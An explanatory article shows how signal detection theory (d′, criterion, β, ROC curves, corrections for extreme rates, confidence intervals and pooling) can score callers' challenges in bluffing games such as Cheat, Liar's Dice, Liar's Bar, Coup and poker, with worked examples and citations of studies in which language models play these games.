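# Scoring Calls and Challenges in Bluffing Games with Signal Detection Theory

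## How a call or challenge becomes a lie-detection decision

In a bluffing game, players have hidden information and can gain by misrepresenting it, and opponents can take a risk to find out whether they have. Examples include Liar's Dice, Cheat, Coup and poker. The same decision recurs in all of them. After one player (the claimant) makes a claim, bid or bet, an opponent (the caller) must judge whether the claimant is lying and either let the claim stand or test it.

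Signal detection theory is the standard account of yes-or-no judgements on imperfect evidence. Psychologists use it to study whether people can hear a faint tone or recognise a face, and medical researchers use it to grade diagnostic tests. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two cases apart, from response bias, which is how readily that person says yes. In a bluffing game, this distinguishes callers who can spot lies from those who just challenge a lot.

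### Four games, one decision

In Liar's Dice, each player rolls five dice under a cup and looks only at their own. A bid names a face and the minimum number of dice showing it under all the cups combined, such as "seven fours". Ones often count as wild. The next player must raise the bid or challenge it. After a challenge, everyone uncovers their dice. The challenger loses a die if there are at least seven fours, and the bidder loses one if there are fewer. The bidder cannot see the other players' dice either, so a bid of seven fours may turn out to be true even if the bidder holds none.

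In Cheat, which Americans know as Bullshit or I Doubt It, players race to get rid of their cards. They take turns laying cards face down and claiming that they match the required rank, which starts at aces, then moves to twos, and so on. Under the usual rules, a player who has no sevens when sevens are required must play something else, so some lies are compulsory (Pagat, *Cheat / Bullshit / I Doubt It*). Anyone who suspects a lie may challenge. If every card matches the rank, the challenger picks up the whole discard pile; otherwise, the claimant does. Bicycle Cards' *Learn to Play* gives the same penalty. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) uses a two-player version for experiments on deception in language models. The opponent answers each play with "Challenge" or "Pass", and the claimant may choose to lay no cards, which removes the compulsory lie.

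Liar's Bar, a 2024 video game, has a card mode that works like Cheat but with a harsher penalty. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had language models play a text version of this mode. A player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they all match the round's target rank; jokers count as a match. Only the next player may challenge. If the challenge exposes a bluff, the bluffer pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers; otherwise, the challenger does. The risk is 1 in 6 on a player's first pull and rises to certainty on the sixth, so the same mistake becomes riskier as the game goes on.

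Coup gives each player two face-down character cards, and most of the useful actions belong to a particular character. Only the Duke, for example, can take three coins from the bank. A player may claim to be the Duke without holding that card, and any other player may challenge the claim. If the claimant cannot or will not show the Duke, they lose a card. If they show it, the challenger loses a card instead. A player who loses both cards is eliminated.

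Poker fits less neatly because a bet is not a statement about cards, so it cannot strictly be false. When a player bets, the opponent may fold (giving up the pot), call (matching the bet) or raise. If a call ends the betting, the players show their hands and the better one wins. "Bluff" here has to mean a bet made with a hand that the analyst has defined as weak, and deciding which hands count as weak is a separate problem. A caller can also be right that the bet was a bluff and still lose the pot because their own hand was even worse.

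The claim is a lie or it isn't, and the caller challenges it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, shown here with their consequences in Cheat.

| | The claim was a lie | The claim was true |
|---|---|---|
| **Caller challenges** | Hit: the claimant picks up the pile | False alarm: the caller picks up the pile |
| **Caller lets it pass** | Miss: the claimant is rid of cards that did not match | Correct rejection: the claimant is rid of cards that did match |

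The caller cannot tell the two outcomes in the bottom row apart because the cards stay face down. People who play Cheat for years therefore get feedback on their challenges but almost none on the claims they let pass. Scoring their decisions requires a record of the hidden cards.

The hit rate is the share of lies that the caller challenges, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the caller challenges. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the hit and false-alarm rates together summarize everything in the table except the raw counts.

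### Evidence and a threshold

The theory came out of radar and perception research. Radar engineers in the 1940s had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise, and by 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox had worked out the general mathematics of such decisions. That same year, the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea back to Gustav Fechner's proposal in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. The same weight feels a little heavier on one lift than on the next, so the lighter of two weights sometimes feels like the heavier one.

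In a game of Cheat, for example, the claimant lays down two cards and announces two sevens. The caller might already hold two sevens, which makes the claim possible but less likely. The claimant might have hesitated, or might be down to the last few cards and desperate to shed them. The theory assumes that the caller combines these cues, deliberately or not, into a single measure of how much the claim looks like a lie. This measure can be drawn as a position on a line, with innocent-looking claims on the left and suspicious ones on the right.

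If claims are placed on a line from least to most suspicious in the caller's eyes, the true claims form one hump and the lies form another, further right if the caller has any skill. The humps overlap because some lies look innocent and some true claims look suspicious. In the simplest version of the theory, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width. The caller picks a threshold and challenges every claim to the right of it. The hit rate is the proportion of lies beyond the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of true claims beyond it.

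A caller who gets more suspicious moves the threshold to the left, which catches more lies but also accuses more honest players. To catch more lies at the same false-alarm rate, the caller needs curves that are further apart, not just a different threshold, and that takes better evidence or better use of it. In this model, a false alarm happens because a true claim looked enough like a lie to cross the threshold, not because the caller guessed wrong.

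Bell curves are an approximation, and sometimes a rough one in card games. For example, a caller who holds three of the four sevens and hears a claim of two sevens has proof of a lie, not just strong evidence.

### Why one percentage is not enough

The hit rate alone doesn't measure how well a caller tells lies from truths. A caller who challenges every claim has a hit rate of 100 per cent but has shown no ability. The problem is harder to spot in less extreme cases. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, compares two observers who both have a hit rate of 0.82, but one has a false-alarm rate of 0.24 and the other 0.40. As callers, they would catch lies equally often, but the one with fewer false alarms would be better at telling lies from truths.

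Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, takes false alarms into account but still mixes skill with suspicion. The Open Encyclopedia gives the example of a memory test in which people had to say which faces they had seen before, with half the faces old and half new. Participant A was right on 84 per cent of both the old and the new faces. Participant B was right on 98 per cent of the old faces but only 50 per cent of the new. Accuracy is therefore 84 per cent for A and 74 per cent for B, but under the theory their memories are equally good. The curves for old and new faces are two standard deviations apart for both participants, and B has a lower threshold for saying "old".

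Now suppose A and B are callers detecting lies instead of recognizing old faces. Another defect of accuracy is that it depends on how often the claimants lie. If half of all claims are lies, A is right 84 per cent of the time and B 74 per cent. If nine claims in ten are lies, A stays at 84 per cent but B rises to 93, although neither caller has changed, because B's weakness with true claims hardly matters when there are so few of them. If only one claim in ten is a lie, a player who never challenges is right 90 per cent of the time.

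### The measures: d′, c, β and the ROC curve

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves themselves, but the two rates are enough to work out the distance. The tool for this is the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets and statistics packages all have it. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

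d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of zero means that the caller challenges lies and truths at the same rate, and so cannot tell them apart. A d′ of 1 indicates modest skill. A and B both had a d′ of 2.

d′ can also be negative, which doesn't mean the same as zero. WISE describes a construction worker who claimed that noise at work had left him totally deaf. In a hearing test he said "yes" on half of the silent trials but on only a tenth of the trials with a sound, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf man would have scored about zero, so to do this much worse than chance he must have heard the sounds and denied it. Likewise, a caller with a clearly negative d′ is picking up real cues but reading them backwards, which is what a skilful claimant wants.

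The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the caller is reluctant to challenge, and a negative c means that the caller is eager to. Sources can differ in sign and zero point, so both need checking before figures are compared. The Open Encyclopedia prints its formula for c without the minus sign, though its discussion puts the eager participant B at −1. WISE measures the criterion from the peak of the noise curve (the truth curve, in a game) instead of from the midpoint, so its two observers get values of 0.71 and 0.25. By the formula above, their c values are −0.10 and −0.33, which are both slightly eager.

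Consider a caller who challenges 69 per cent of lies and 31 per cent of true claims. Since z(0.69) is 0.496 and z(0.31) is −0.496, d′ is 0.99 and c is 0. This caller has some ability to tell lies from true claims and no bias towards or against challenging.

β describes the same threshold in terms of evidence. It is the height of the lie curve at the threshold divided by the height of the truth curve there: how much likelier the evidence must be under a lie than under a truth before the caller challenges. For two bell curves of equal width the division simplifies to

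β = e^(c × d′)

When c is 0, β is 1, and the caller challenges whenever the evidence favours a lie, however slightly. Participant B's β is about 0.12, so as a caller, B would challenge even when the evidence was eight times more likely under a truth than under a lie. This may be reasonable, because the right threshold depends on how common lies are and what the caller gains or loses from each outcome.

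The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) shows every combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate that a caller would produce by moving only the threshold. The false-alarm rate is on the horizontal axis and the hit rate is on the vertical. For bell curves of equal width, the formula is H = Φ(d′ + z(F)), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position back into a proportion. A caller with no skill gets a straight diagonal, and the better the caller, the more the curve bows towards the top left corner. The table shows four points on the curve for a d′ of about 1. One is the caller from the small calculation, and the other three come from exercises by WISE.

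| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very eager | 0.85 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.59 |
| Eager | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.79 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Very reluctant | 0.30 | 0.065 | 1.02 | 2.7 |

During a game, the players in the top and bottom rows would look like opposites. One accuses more than half of the honest players and the other lets 70 per cent of the lies go by, yet they are equally good at telling lies from honest claims. However, a single run of yes-or-no decisions gives only one point on the curve, and the rest of the curve depends on the assumption about the bell curves.

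### What should describe a caller's skill?

Published tests don't always report hit and false-alarm rates. WOLF is a test in which language models play Werewolf, a party game where hidden werewolves pose as villagers. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that players in WOLF detected deception with a precision of 71 to 73 per cent and an overall accuracy of roughly 52 per cent. Precision is the share of accusations that catch a lie, so the players look fairly good on that measure despite their poor accuracy. Without knowing what share of statements were lies, we can't work out how readily the players accused or how well they told lies from truth. Assuming that both figures describe the same set of yes-or-no judgements and that precision was 72 per cent, a lie rate of 50 per cent would mean that the players accused fewer than 5 per cent of all statements and had a d′ of about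 0.4. A lie rate of 70 per cent would mean that they accused half of all statements and had a d′ of about 0.1.

d′ is a natural first measure of a caller's skill because it separates the ability to detect bluffs from eagerness to challenge, which distorts the hit rate and accuracy. But signal detection theory grew out of work on tones and flashes of light, while in a bluffing game the claimant chooses when to lie and may do it well or badly. A caller's d′ therefore depends partly on the opponent. It can also reflect simple counting, since some of the evidence is in the caller's own hand. And a caller with a high d′ can still lose by challenging when the possible gain doesn't justify the risk.

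## Deciding what counts as a lie and as a challenge

All the measures above use counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. To get those counts, the analyst has to decide whether each claim was a lie and whether each response was a challenge. In Cheat, the cards show whether a claim was a lie. In Liar's Dice and poker, the analyst has to choose a rule, and two reasonable rules can give the same caller very different scores.

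### Claims about the claimant's own cards

A claim in Cheat or Liar's Bar concerns only the cards that the claimant has just put down. For their two-player version of Cheat, which they call Bluff, Merrill and Srivastava label a play deceptive if any of the cards put down is of a different rank from the one announced, and honest otherwise. One wrong card in three is enough. Zeng and Rudzicz write the equivalent rule for Liar's Bar as a formula. If X is the set of cards played and T is the target rank, then

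y(X) = the number of cards in X that are neither T nor a joker

and the play is honest if y(X) = 0 and a bluff if y(X) ≥ 1.

Claimants can see their own cards, so a false claim is nearly always insincere, except when the claimant blunders. Merrill and Srivastava's players pick cards by their position in the hand, so a model that miscounts could make a false claim by mistake. False claims that players are forced to make in ordinary Cheat also count as lies under this rule. None of this matters much for scoring the caller, whose job is to spot false claims, whatever the reason for them.

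Plays of zero cards are more of a problem because they cannot be false, so the caller has nothing to detect. Merrill and Srivastava label them honest, which makes sense in a study of deception, but they should be left out of the calculation here. Suppose a caller challenges 30 out of 100 true claims that involve cards, a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Adding 50 unchallenged zero-card plays cuts the rate to 0.20. With a hit rate of 0.50, d′ rises from 0.52 to 0.84, although the caller is no better at detecting lies. Challenging a zero-card play is a failure to understand the rules, and it happens in Merrill and Srivastava's sample prompt, where a player challenges a play of no cards and picks up the pile.

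### Bids about everyone's dice

In Liar's Dice, the bidder doesn't know whether the bid is true, but the payoff depends on whether it is. In the one-die-per-player version described in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a challenge succeeds only if the bid is false, whatever the bidder believed.

Wall Street traders played a close relative, Liar's Poker, with the serial numbers on dollar bills. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) reprints rules from the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Under these rules, a bid of "5 sevens" is an estimate that all the players' numbers together contain at least five sevens. The bidder need not hold all five, so a sincere bid can turn out to be false.

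A bid could count as a lie if it was false, or if the bidder did not believe it, meaning that it was more likely false than true given the bidder's own dice. A stricter standard appears in *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested game-playing agents against several characters, including an "Honest" Liar's Dice player who bids only what their own dice show and treats anything higher as a bluff.

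These standards can give different results for the same bid. Suppose two players have five dice each, ones are wild, and the claimant bids four fives. Each die that the claimant can't see has a 1 in 3 chance of counting as a five. The table shows two possible deals.

| | First deal | Second deal |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's dice that count as fives | 3 | 0 |
| Chance of a true bid, as the claimant sees it | 87% | 5% |
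| Caller's dice that count as fives | 0 | 4 |
| Is the bid false? | Yes | No |
| Did the claimant disbelieve it? | No | Yes |
| Does it exceed the claimant's own dice? | Yes | Yes |

In the first deal, the claimant needs one more five among the caller's five dice. The chance of that is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 0.87, so the bid is sensible, although it turns out to be wrong. In the second deal, the claimant has nothing that counts toward the bid and needs four fives from the caller. That bid is a reckless bluff, but it turns out to be right.

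The second deal shows why the belief label is a poor way to score challenges. The caller sees four fives and knows that the bid is true, so a challenge would certainly lose, but the belief label counts letting the bid stand as a miss. The truth label matches what the caller wins and loses by challenging. If a tester wants to know whether the caller can tell when an opponent is bluffing, it is better to ask that separately than to infer it from the challenges.

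The belief label is also harder to apply, because a bidder learns from earlier bids. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) has an exercise with six players and five dice each. A player should expect about eight twos among the other 25 dice, so to bid thirteen sincerely they should hold five, which is very unlikely. But if the two previous players bid eleven and twelve twos, the bidder may reasonably think that those players hold more than their share, and can sincerely bid thirteen with fewer than five. To decide whether the bid was sincere, the analyst needs a theory of how much the bidder trusts the other players.

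### Bets that assert nothing

Definitions of a poker bluff differ subtly. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) defines it as an aggressive action with a hand that is unlikely to be best if called. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) defines it as a bet or raise with a hand that is likely to be weaker than those the opponent would call with, which makes the dependence on the opponent explicit. For example, betting a middling pair may be a bluff against someone who calls only with strong hands, but not against someone who calls with almost anything.

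To count bluffs, an analyst needs a cut-off for the chance of winning, below which a bet counts as a bluff. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, start with aggressive actions by players who have a low chance of winning. They then use a language model to judge from the player's reasoning whether the bluff was intentional. Hands that can still improve are hard to classify with any such cut-off. With two cards to come, a player who has four cards of one suit and can win only by completing the flush has about a 35 per cent chance of doing so. A bet with that hand is a bluff under a cut-off of 40 per cent but not under one of 30. Poker players call such a bet a semi-bluff. Scoring only bets made after the last card avoids the problem but shrinks the sample.

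*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) applied two definitions of a bluff to a simplified poker game between two trained programs. The first counted any raise with no pair and a card below a ten. The second required the hand to be weaker than those players typically held when taking the same action, and the raise to earn more than checking or calling. Fewer raises met the second definition. A bluff counted as successful if the opponent folded immediately. That fold is a miss for the caller, so changing the definition changes which bets are used to calculate the caller's hit rate.

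Another option is to count any bet as a bluff if the claimant's hand loses to the caller's. The invented figures below are for 100 bets on the last round.

| Claimant's hand | Bets | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, and worse than the caller's | 24 | 17 |
| Weak, but better than the caller's | 6 | 1 |
| Not weak, but worse than the caller's | 16 | 15 |
| Not weak, and better than the caller's | 54 | 6 |

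If a bluff is defined as a bet with a weak hand, the caller called 18 of 30 bluffs and 21 of the 70 other bets, which gives a hit rate of 0.60, a false-alarm rate of 0.30 and a d′ of 0.78. If a bluff is instead defined as a bet with a hand that loses to the caller's, the caller called 32 of 40 bluffs and 7 of the 60 other bets, which gives a hit rate of 0.80, a false-alarm rate of 0.12 and a d′ of about 2.

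The calls are the same under both definitions, but the second depends on the caller's own hand, and players call more often when they hold good cards. Someone who ignored the opponent and called with every good hand would do well on it. The second definition is therefore a fair measure of whether the calls were right, but a misleading measure of bluff detection. The analyst should choose a definition before anyone looks at the calls.

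### What counts as a challenge

The alternative to a challenge is a pass in Cheat, usually a fold in poker and a higher bid in Liar's Dice. A caller who raises the bid doesn't necessarily believe the previous one. They may think it is 60 per cent likely to be false and still raise, because a particular higher bid looks safer than a challenge. A challenge doesn't always show suspicion either. Chen and colleagues tell their Honest character to challenge only when every legal raise would be a bluff, however suspicious the bid. High bids are false more often than low ones and also leave fewer honest raises, so the character is likely to challenge false bids more often than true ones and have a positive d′.

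The log should therefore include the raises available at each decision. If no higher bid could be true, as after a bid of six sixes with only six dice in play, the challenge is forced and should be left out of the calculation. Cases in which a raise is possible but unattractive are harder. One option is to set a limit in advance, such as a 20 per cent chance that the best available raise is true given the caller's own dice, and report the scores with and without the decisions that fall below it.

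Liar's Bar also forces a challenge when everyone else has run out of cards. The game automatically plays the last player's remaining cards and challenges them. No player chose to make this challenge, so it should not count toward anyone's score. Answers that the software can't read should not count either, because treating them as passes would make the model look more trusting than it is. Zeng and Rudzicz record these answers as aborted actions during play, and fewer than 3 per cent of the responses from each of their open-weight models were unreadable.

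Scoring also depends on who may challenge. In Liar's Bar, only the next player can, so each play produces one decision by one player. In Coup, any opponent can, and the first to speak takes the opportunity away from the rest. The others' silence shouldn't then be scored as letting the claim pass, because they may have been about to challenge. A test with language models can avoid this problem by asking every opponent privately before announcing any answer.

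Liar's Poker is more complicated because there is no count until all the other players have challenged. With three players, the next player may still raise after the first challenge. Even after everyone has challenged, the bidder may raise the bid once. Solly, the program that Dewey and colleagues trained, did this in about a third of its three-player hands, while its human opponents each did it in about 8 per cent. In those hands, both opponents had challenged a bid that was never checked by a count.

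### What the players never find out

In Liar's Bar, as in Cheat, the cards behind an unchallenged claim stay hidden. This partial verification limits what anyone can learn from records kept at the table.

If a caller hears 100 claims, challenges 40 and catches 24 lies, challenge precision is 60 per cent. The hit rate is 24 divided by the total number of lies, which depends on how many of the 60 unchallenged claims were lies.

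| Lies among the 60 claims let pass | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The same record at the table could therefore come from a good caller or from one who can't tell lies from truths at all.

Published results often stop at this point. Dewey and colleagues, for example, report that GPT-4.1 won 40 per cent of 1,000 two-player hands of Liar's Poker against Solly, with 66 per cent of its wins coming from challenges. Solly won the other 60 per cent, with 83 per cent of its wins coming from bids. So about 264 of GPT-4.1's final challenges were right and about 498 were wrong, a precision of 35 per cent. That is a poor record, but without data on the bids that GPT-4.1 raised instead of challenging, we can't tell whether it failed to recognise false bids or was too eager to challenge.

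Liar's Dice is a partial exception. When a challenge ends the round, everyone uncovers their dice, so anyone who wrote down the bids can check all of them, including those that players raised instead of challenging. Under the Salomon Brothers rules for Liar's Poker, players reveal only how many of the challenged digit they hold, so the only earlier bids anyone can check are those on the same digit.

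For other games, the labels can come from a log kept by the game engine, the software that deals the cards and applies the rules. Merrill and Srivastava distinguish the participant's view, with its hidden cards, from an oracle view of the whole game, and they use the oracle view to label every play. The log should record each claim with the cards behind it, the caller's own cards, the options open to the caller and the response. The labels must stay hidden from the players during the game. In Liar's Bar, players also score points for not challenging an honest play, so updating the score after every turn would reveal whether the play was honest. With physical cards, a referee can note each play before it goes face down.

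### Claims that the caller can check

A claim is provably false if no deal consistent with what the caller has seen could make it true. For example, a caller who holds three of the four sevens can rule out a claim of two sevens without having to judge whether the other player is bluffing.

Suppose a caller faces 100 lies, 20 of them provably false. The caller challenges all 20 and 40 of the other 80. The hit rate is 0.60 with the provable lies and 0.50 without them. If the false-alarm rate is 0.30, d′ is 0.78 with them and 0.52 without. The lower figure is the better guide to how the caller handles real doubt. The provable lies belong in a separate count, which is also useful because it shows how often the caller either overlooked the evidence or decided that a challenge wasn't worth making.

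Provably true claims need the same treatment, since they add easy correct rejections. In one of Chen and colleagues' sample prompts, each player has two dice and ones are wild. The caller holds a one and a three and faces a bid of two threes, so a challenge is bound to fail. The reference strategy printed with the example still challenges 18 per cent of the time, so we can't assume callers will always get these cases right.

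What counts as provable depends on the information the caller has. Merrill and Srivastava's sample prompt shows only the last four turns. A player with a good memory might recall putting two sevens in the pile six turns ago, but a model working from that prompt alone wouldn't have that information. The engine should check each claim against the information available to the caller, not the full history.

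A caller can sometimes prove that a player has lied without proving that the latest claim is a lie. Zeng and Rudzicz give every player two target cards, two non-matching cards and a joker, so each hand has exactly three cards that can be played honestly. Nobody can play more than three cards at once, so the make-up of the hand never proves that a particular play is false. But once a player has put down a fourth card in a round, at least one of their plays must have been a bluff. The rules given to the models don't mention this fixed make-up, and a caller who worked it out could still lose a challenge, because only the latest play can be challenged. If the bluff was only in an earlier play, the caller pulls the trigger despite being right that the player lied.

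## Computing sensitivity and bias from a game log

Once every claim in the log is labeled true or a lie and every response is labeled a challenge or a pass, a few lines of a spreadsheet can compute the scores. For example, an invented log has 200 claims, 60 of them lies, with the provable cases already removed. Caller A challenges 30 of the lies and 14 of the true claims. Caller B, facing the same mix, challenges 54 lies and 70 true claims. Caller C never challenges.

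### From counts to scores

A's hit rate is 30/60 = 0.50, and A's false-alarm rate is 14/140 = 0.10. Dividing by all 200 claims or by the number of challenges is an easy mistake and gives a different quantity.

Next, turn each rate into a z-score, using NORM.S.INV in Excel or qnorm in the statistics language R. For A, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Then

d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28

c = −½ [0 + (−1.28)] = +0.64

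| | Caller A | Caller B | Caller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies challenged, out of 60 | 30 | 54 | 0 |
| Truths challenged, out of 140 | 14 | 70 | 0 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| c | +0.64 | −0.64 | no finite value |
| Challenge precision | 68% | 44% | no challenges |
| Accuracy | 78% | 62% | 70% |

A and B are equally perceptive by this measure. A scores much higher on precision and accuracy only because A waits for stronger evidence and most claims are true. The better threshold depends on the stakes. C beats B on accuracy by eight points without ever making a judgement, because 70 per cent of the claims were true.

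C's d′ is zero by convention. Both of C's rates are 0, and the z-score for a rate of 0 is minus infinity, so the formula subtracts minus infinity from itself, which is undefined. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that most researchers set d′ to zero when both rates are 0 or both are 1.

### When a rate is zero or one

No such convention helps when only one rate is extreme. Suppose caller D challenges three times in the same log and is right every time. D's hit rate is 0.05 and the false-alarm rate is 0, so d′ is infinite. That value isn't believable, because D would sooner or later accuse an honest player in a longer log, so it is sensible to replace the zero with a small number.

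The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of lies and of truths, before calculating the rates. It applies to every caller, even those without extreme rates. The 1/(2N) rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/N and 1 with (N − 0.5)/N. Some researchers use fixed replacement values, usually 0.01 and 0.99, regardless of N. D's score under each rule is below, along with the score under a much smaller replacement that Miller (1996) tried in *The sampling distribution of d'* to see how much the choice mattered.

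| Correction | D's hit rate | D's false-alarm rate | D's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 0 with 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.0100 | 0.68 |
| 1/(2N) rule | 0.050 | 0.0036 | 1.05 |
| Log-linear rule | 0.057 | 0.0035 | 1.12 |
| Count 0 false alarms as 0.0001 of one | 0.050 | 0.0000007 | 3.18 |

D is therefore either a good deal worse than A or far better, depending on an arbitrary number the analyst chose. The log-linear rule changes d′ by less than 0.04 for A and B. The problem affects only callers who challenge almost never or almost always.

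Fixed values such as 0.01 are the hardest to defend because they don't change with the amount of evidence. In a log with 1,000 true claims, a caller with no false alarms would get a rate of 0.01, twice that of a caller with five. In a short test, fixed values can be too extreme. Gunderson and ten Brinke (2021), in *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation of Older (vs. Young)*, showed 119 adults twelve videos of people pleading for the return of a missing relative, six of whom had been convicted of murdering that relative. They replaced rates of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. A judge who spotted all six liars and accused three of the six honest pleaders would get a d′ of 2.33 under that rule, but 1.38 under the 1/(2N) rule.

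The evidence leans towards the log-linear rule over the 1/(2N) rule. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated observers with a known d′, 10,000 times for each combination of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear estimates were generally closer to the true value and always too low on average, while the 1/(2N) estimates could be too high or too low. The bias grew as the threshold became more extreme. For a very eager observer with a true d′ of 1, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56 after 100 trials. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection*, still kept the 1/(2N) rule, citing an objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically eager observers.

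Lies and truths rarely come in equal numbers in a game log, and this can distort the log-linear correction. Applied to C, who never challenged, the rule gives a hit rate of 0.5/61 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/141, which produce a d′ of 0.29. The hit rate is higher only because the added half-event is a larger share of 60 lies than of 140 truths. When truths outnumber lies, the rule can therefore overstate the sensitivity of a caller who almost never challenges, so the tester should state how many challenges lie behind each d′. If two reasonable corrections give results that differ as much as they do for D, the log is too short to score that caller.

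### How much the score could move

Even without extreme rates, 60 lies is a small sample. The usual formula for the variance of d′ comes from Gourevitch and Galanter (1967), and Suero and colleagues write it out. With L lies and T truths,

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [L × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [T × φ(z(F))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For A, the two terms are 0.026 and 0.021. Their sum has a square root of 0.217, which is the standard error, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.71. B's interval is 0.80 to 1.76. The variance of c is a quarter of the variance of d′, so A's c lies between 0.43 and 0.85 and B's between −0.88 and −0.40.

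The log therefore shows that A and B have different thresholds, but not that they are equally good. If the two callers judged separate sets of claims, the interval for the difference between their d′ scores runs from −0.64 to +0.64. Each would need to judge roughly 900 claims with this mix of lies and truths to distinguish a difference of 0.3 from chance.

Miller checked the formula by calculating the exact distribution of d′. For every possible number of hits from 0 to L, his method computes the binomial probability and converts the hit rate to a z-score, then does the same for false alarms. He found the standard interval accurate once there were 50 to 100 trials of each kind, if d′ was no more than about 2.5. Outside that range the formula can be badly off. With 16 lies, 16 truths and a true d′ of 3, it gives a variance more than twice the real one. Suero and colleagues recommend Miller's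 method, which did at least as well as the formula in every condition of their simulations with 20 to 80 trials of each kind.

Both methods assume that trials are independent, but claims in a card game aren't. One opponent may have an obvious habit that gives away every lie in a match. A caller who has just picked up a large pile may stop challenging for a while. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* addresses the same problem in medical research, where a scan can yield several observations per patient. Treating such observations as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

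Resampling whole games deals with this. If the log holds 20 games, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then adds up the hits and false alarms in the drawn games and computes d′ from the totals. The analyst repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the d′ values form the interval.

Suppose A's 200 claims came from 20 games with three lies and seven truths each. A caught all three lies in five games, two in another five, one in another five and none in the rest. A also made two false alarms in each of seven games, with no relation to how many lies A caught in those games. The totals are still 30 hits and 14 false alarms, and d′ is still 1.28, but resampling the games gives an interval of about 0.8 to 1.9, some 30 per cent wider than the formula's. If the same opponent appears in many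 games, the analyst should resample opponents instead, because 20 games against one player are weak evidence of how the caller would do against another. If A and B played the same deals against the same bluffers, the analyst can draw the same games for both in each resample and record the difference between them.

*Variation of d′ estimates in two versions of the A-Not A task* describes repeated tests on a small group of people. Even under these controlled conditions, their scores varied more than the theoretical formulas predicted, so some small differences that pass a significance test may not be real.

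### Adding games together

Resampling adds up the counts from many games before computing d′, which is safe only if the caller's threshold stays roughly constant. A caller might behave like A in half of a test and like B in the other half, perhaps because a wrong challenge carries a larger penalty in some rounds. The combined record would then have 84 hits from 120 lies and 84 false alarms from 280 truths. These rates of 0.70 and 0.30 give a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0, even though the caller's d′ was 1.28 throughout and c was never 0.

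The loss occurs because the ROC curve bows upwards, so averaging two points on it gives a point below it, on the curve of a less sensitive caller. The drop grows as the thresholds get further apart. A model that sensibly adjusts its threshold to the stakes could therefore appear less sensitive than one that never adjusts.

Pooling opponents can also produce a positive d′ for a caller who can't tell lies from truths at all. Suppose such a caller challenges 80 per cent of claims by a notorious liar, who makes 80 false claims in 100, and 20 per cent of claims by a mostly honest player, who makes 20. Against each opponent, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is zero. Pooled, the caller has 68 hits from 100 lies and 32 false alarms from 100 truths, which gives a d′ of 0.94. The pooled figure reflects knowledge of who lies often, which is useful in a game but is different from the ability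 to tell one player's lies from the same player's truths.

Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with similar sensitivity and bias. Scoring each game separately and averaging the results avoids pooling, but a game with only three lies often produces rates of 0 or 1, and the scores then depend mostly on how those rates are corrected. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments comparing two groups of equally sensitive people, one with 20 trials of each kind per person and the other with 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly better on a standard test in 8.8 per cent of the experiments, instead of the expected 2.5 per cent. Two equally sensitive language models could also appear to differ if one of them played far fewer games.

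For most logs, the workable compromise is to pool games with the same opponent and stakes, compute d′ for each group, and average across groups. Keeping the groups similar in size prevents Miller's bias from favouring one caller. A multilevel model estimates a typical d′ and threshold and how much they vary, and it uses sparse groups more efficiently. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for the multilevel approach and supplies R code.

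### Asking for a probability first

A record of challenges and passes gives one point on the ROC curve. The tester can get more points by asking the caller, before it acts, how likely the claim is to be false. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes a version in which people make a choice and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 100. Each level of the scale then serves as a threshold the caller might have used.

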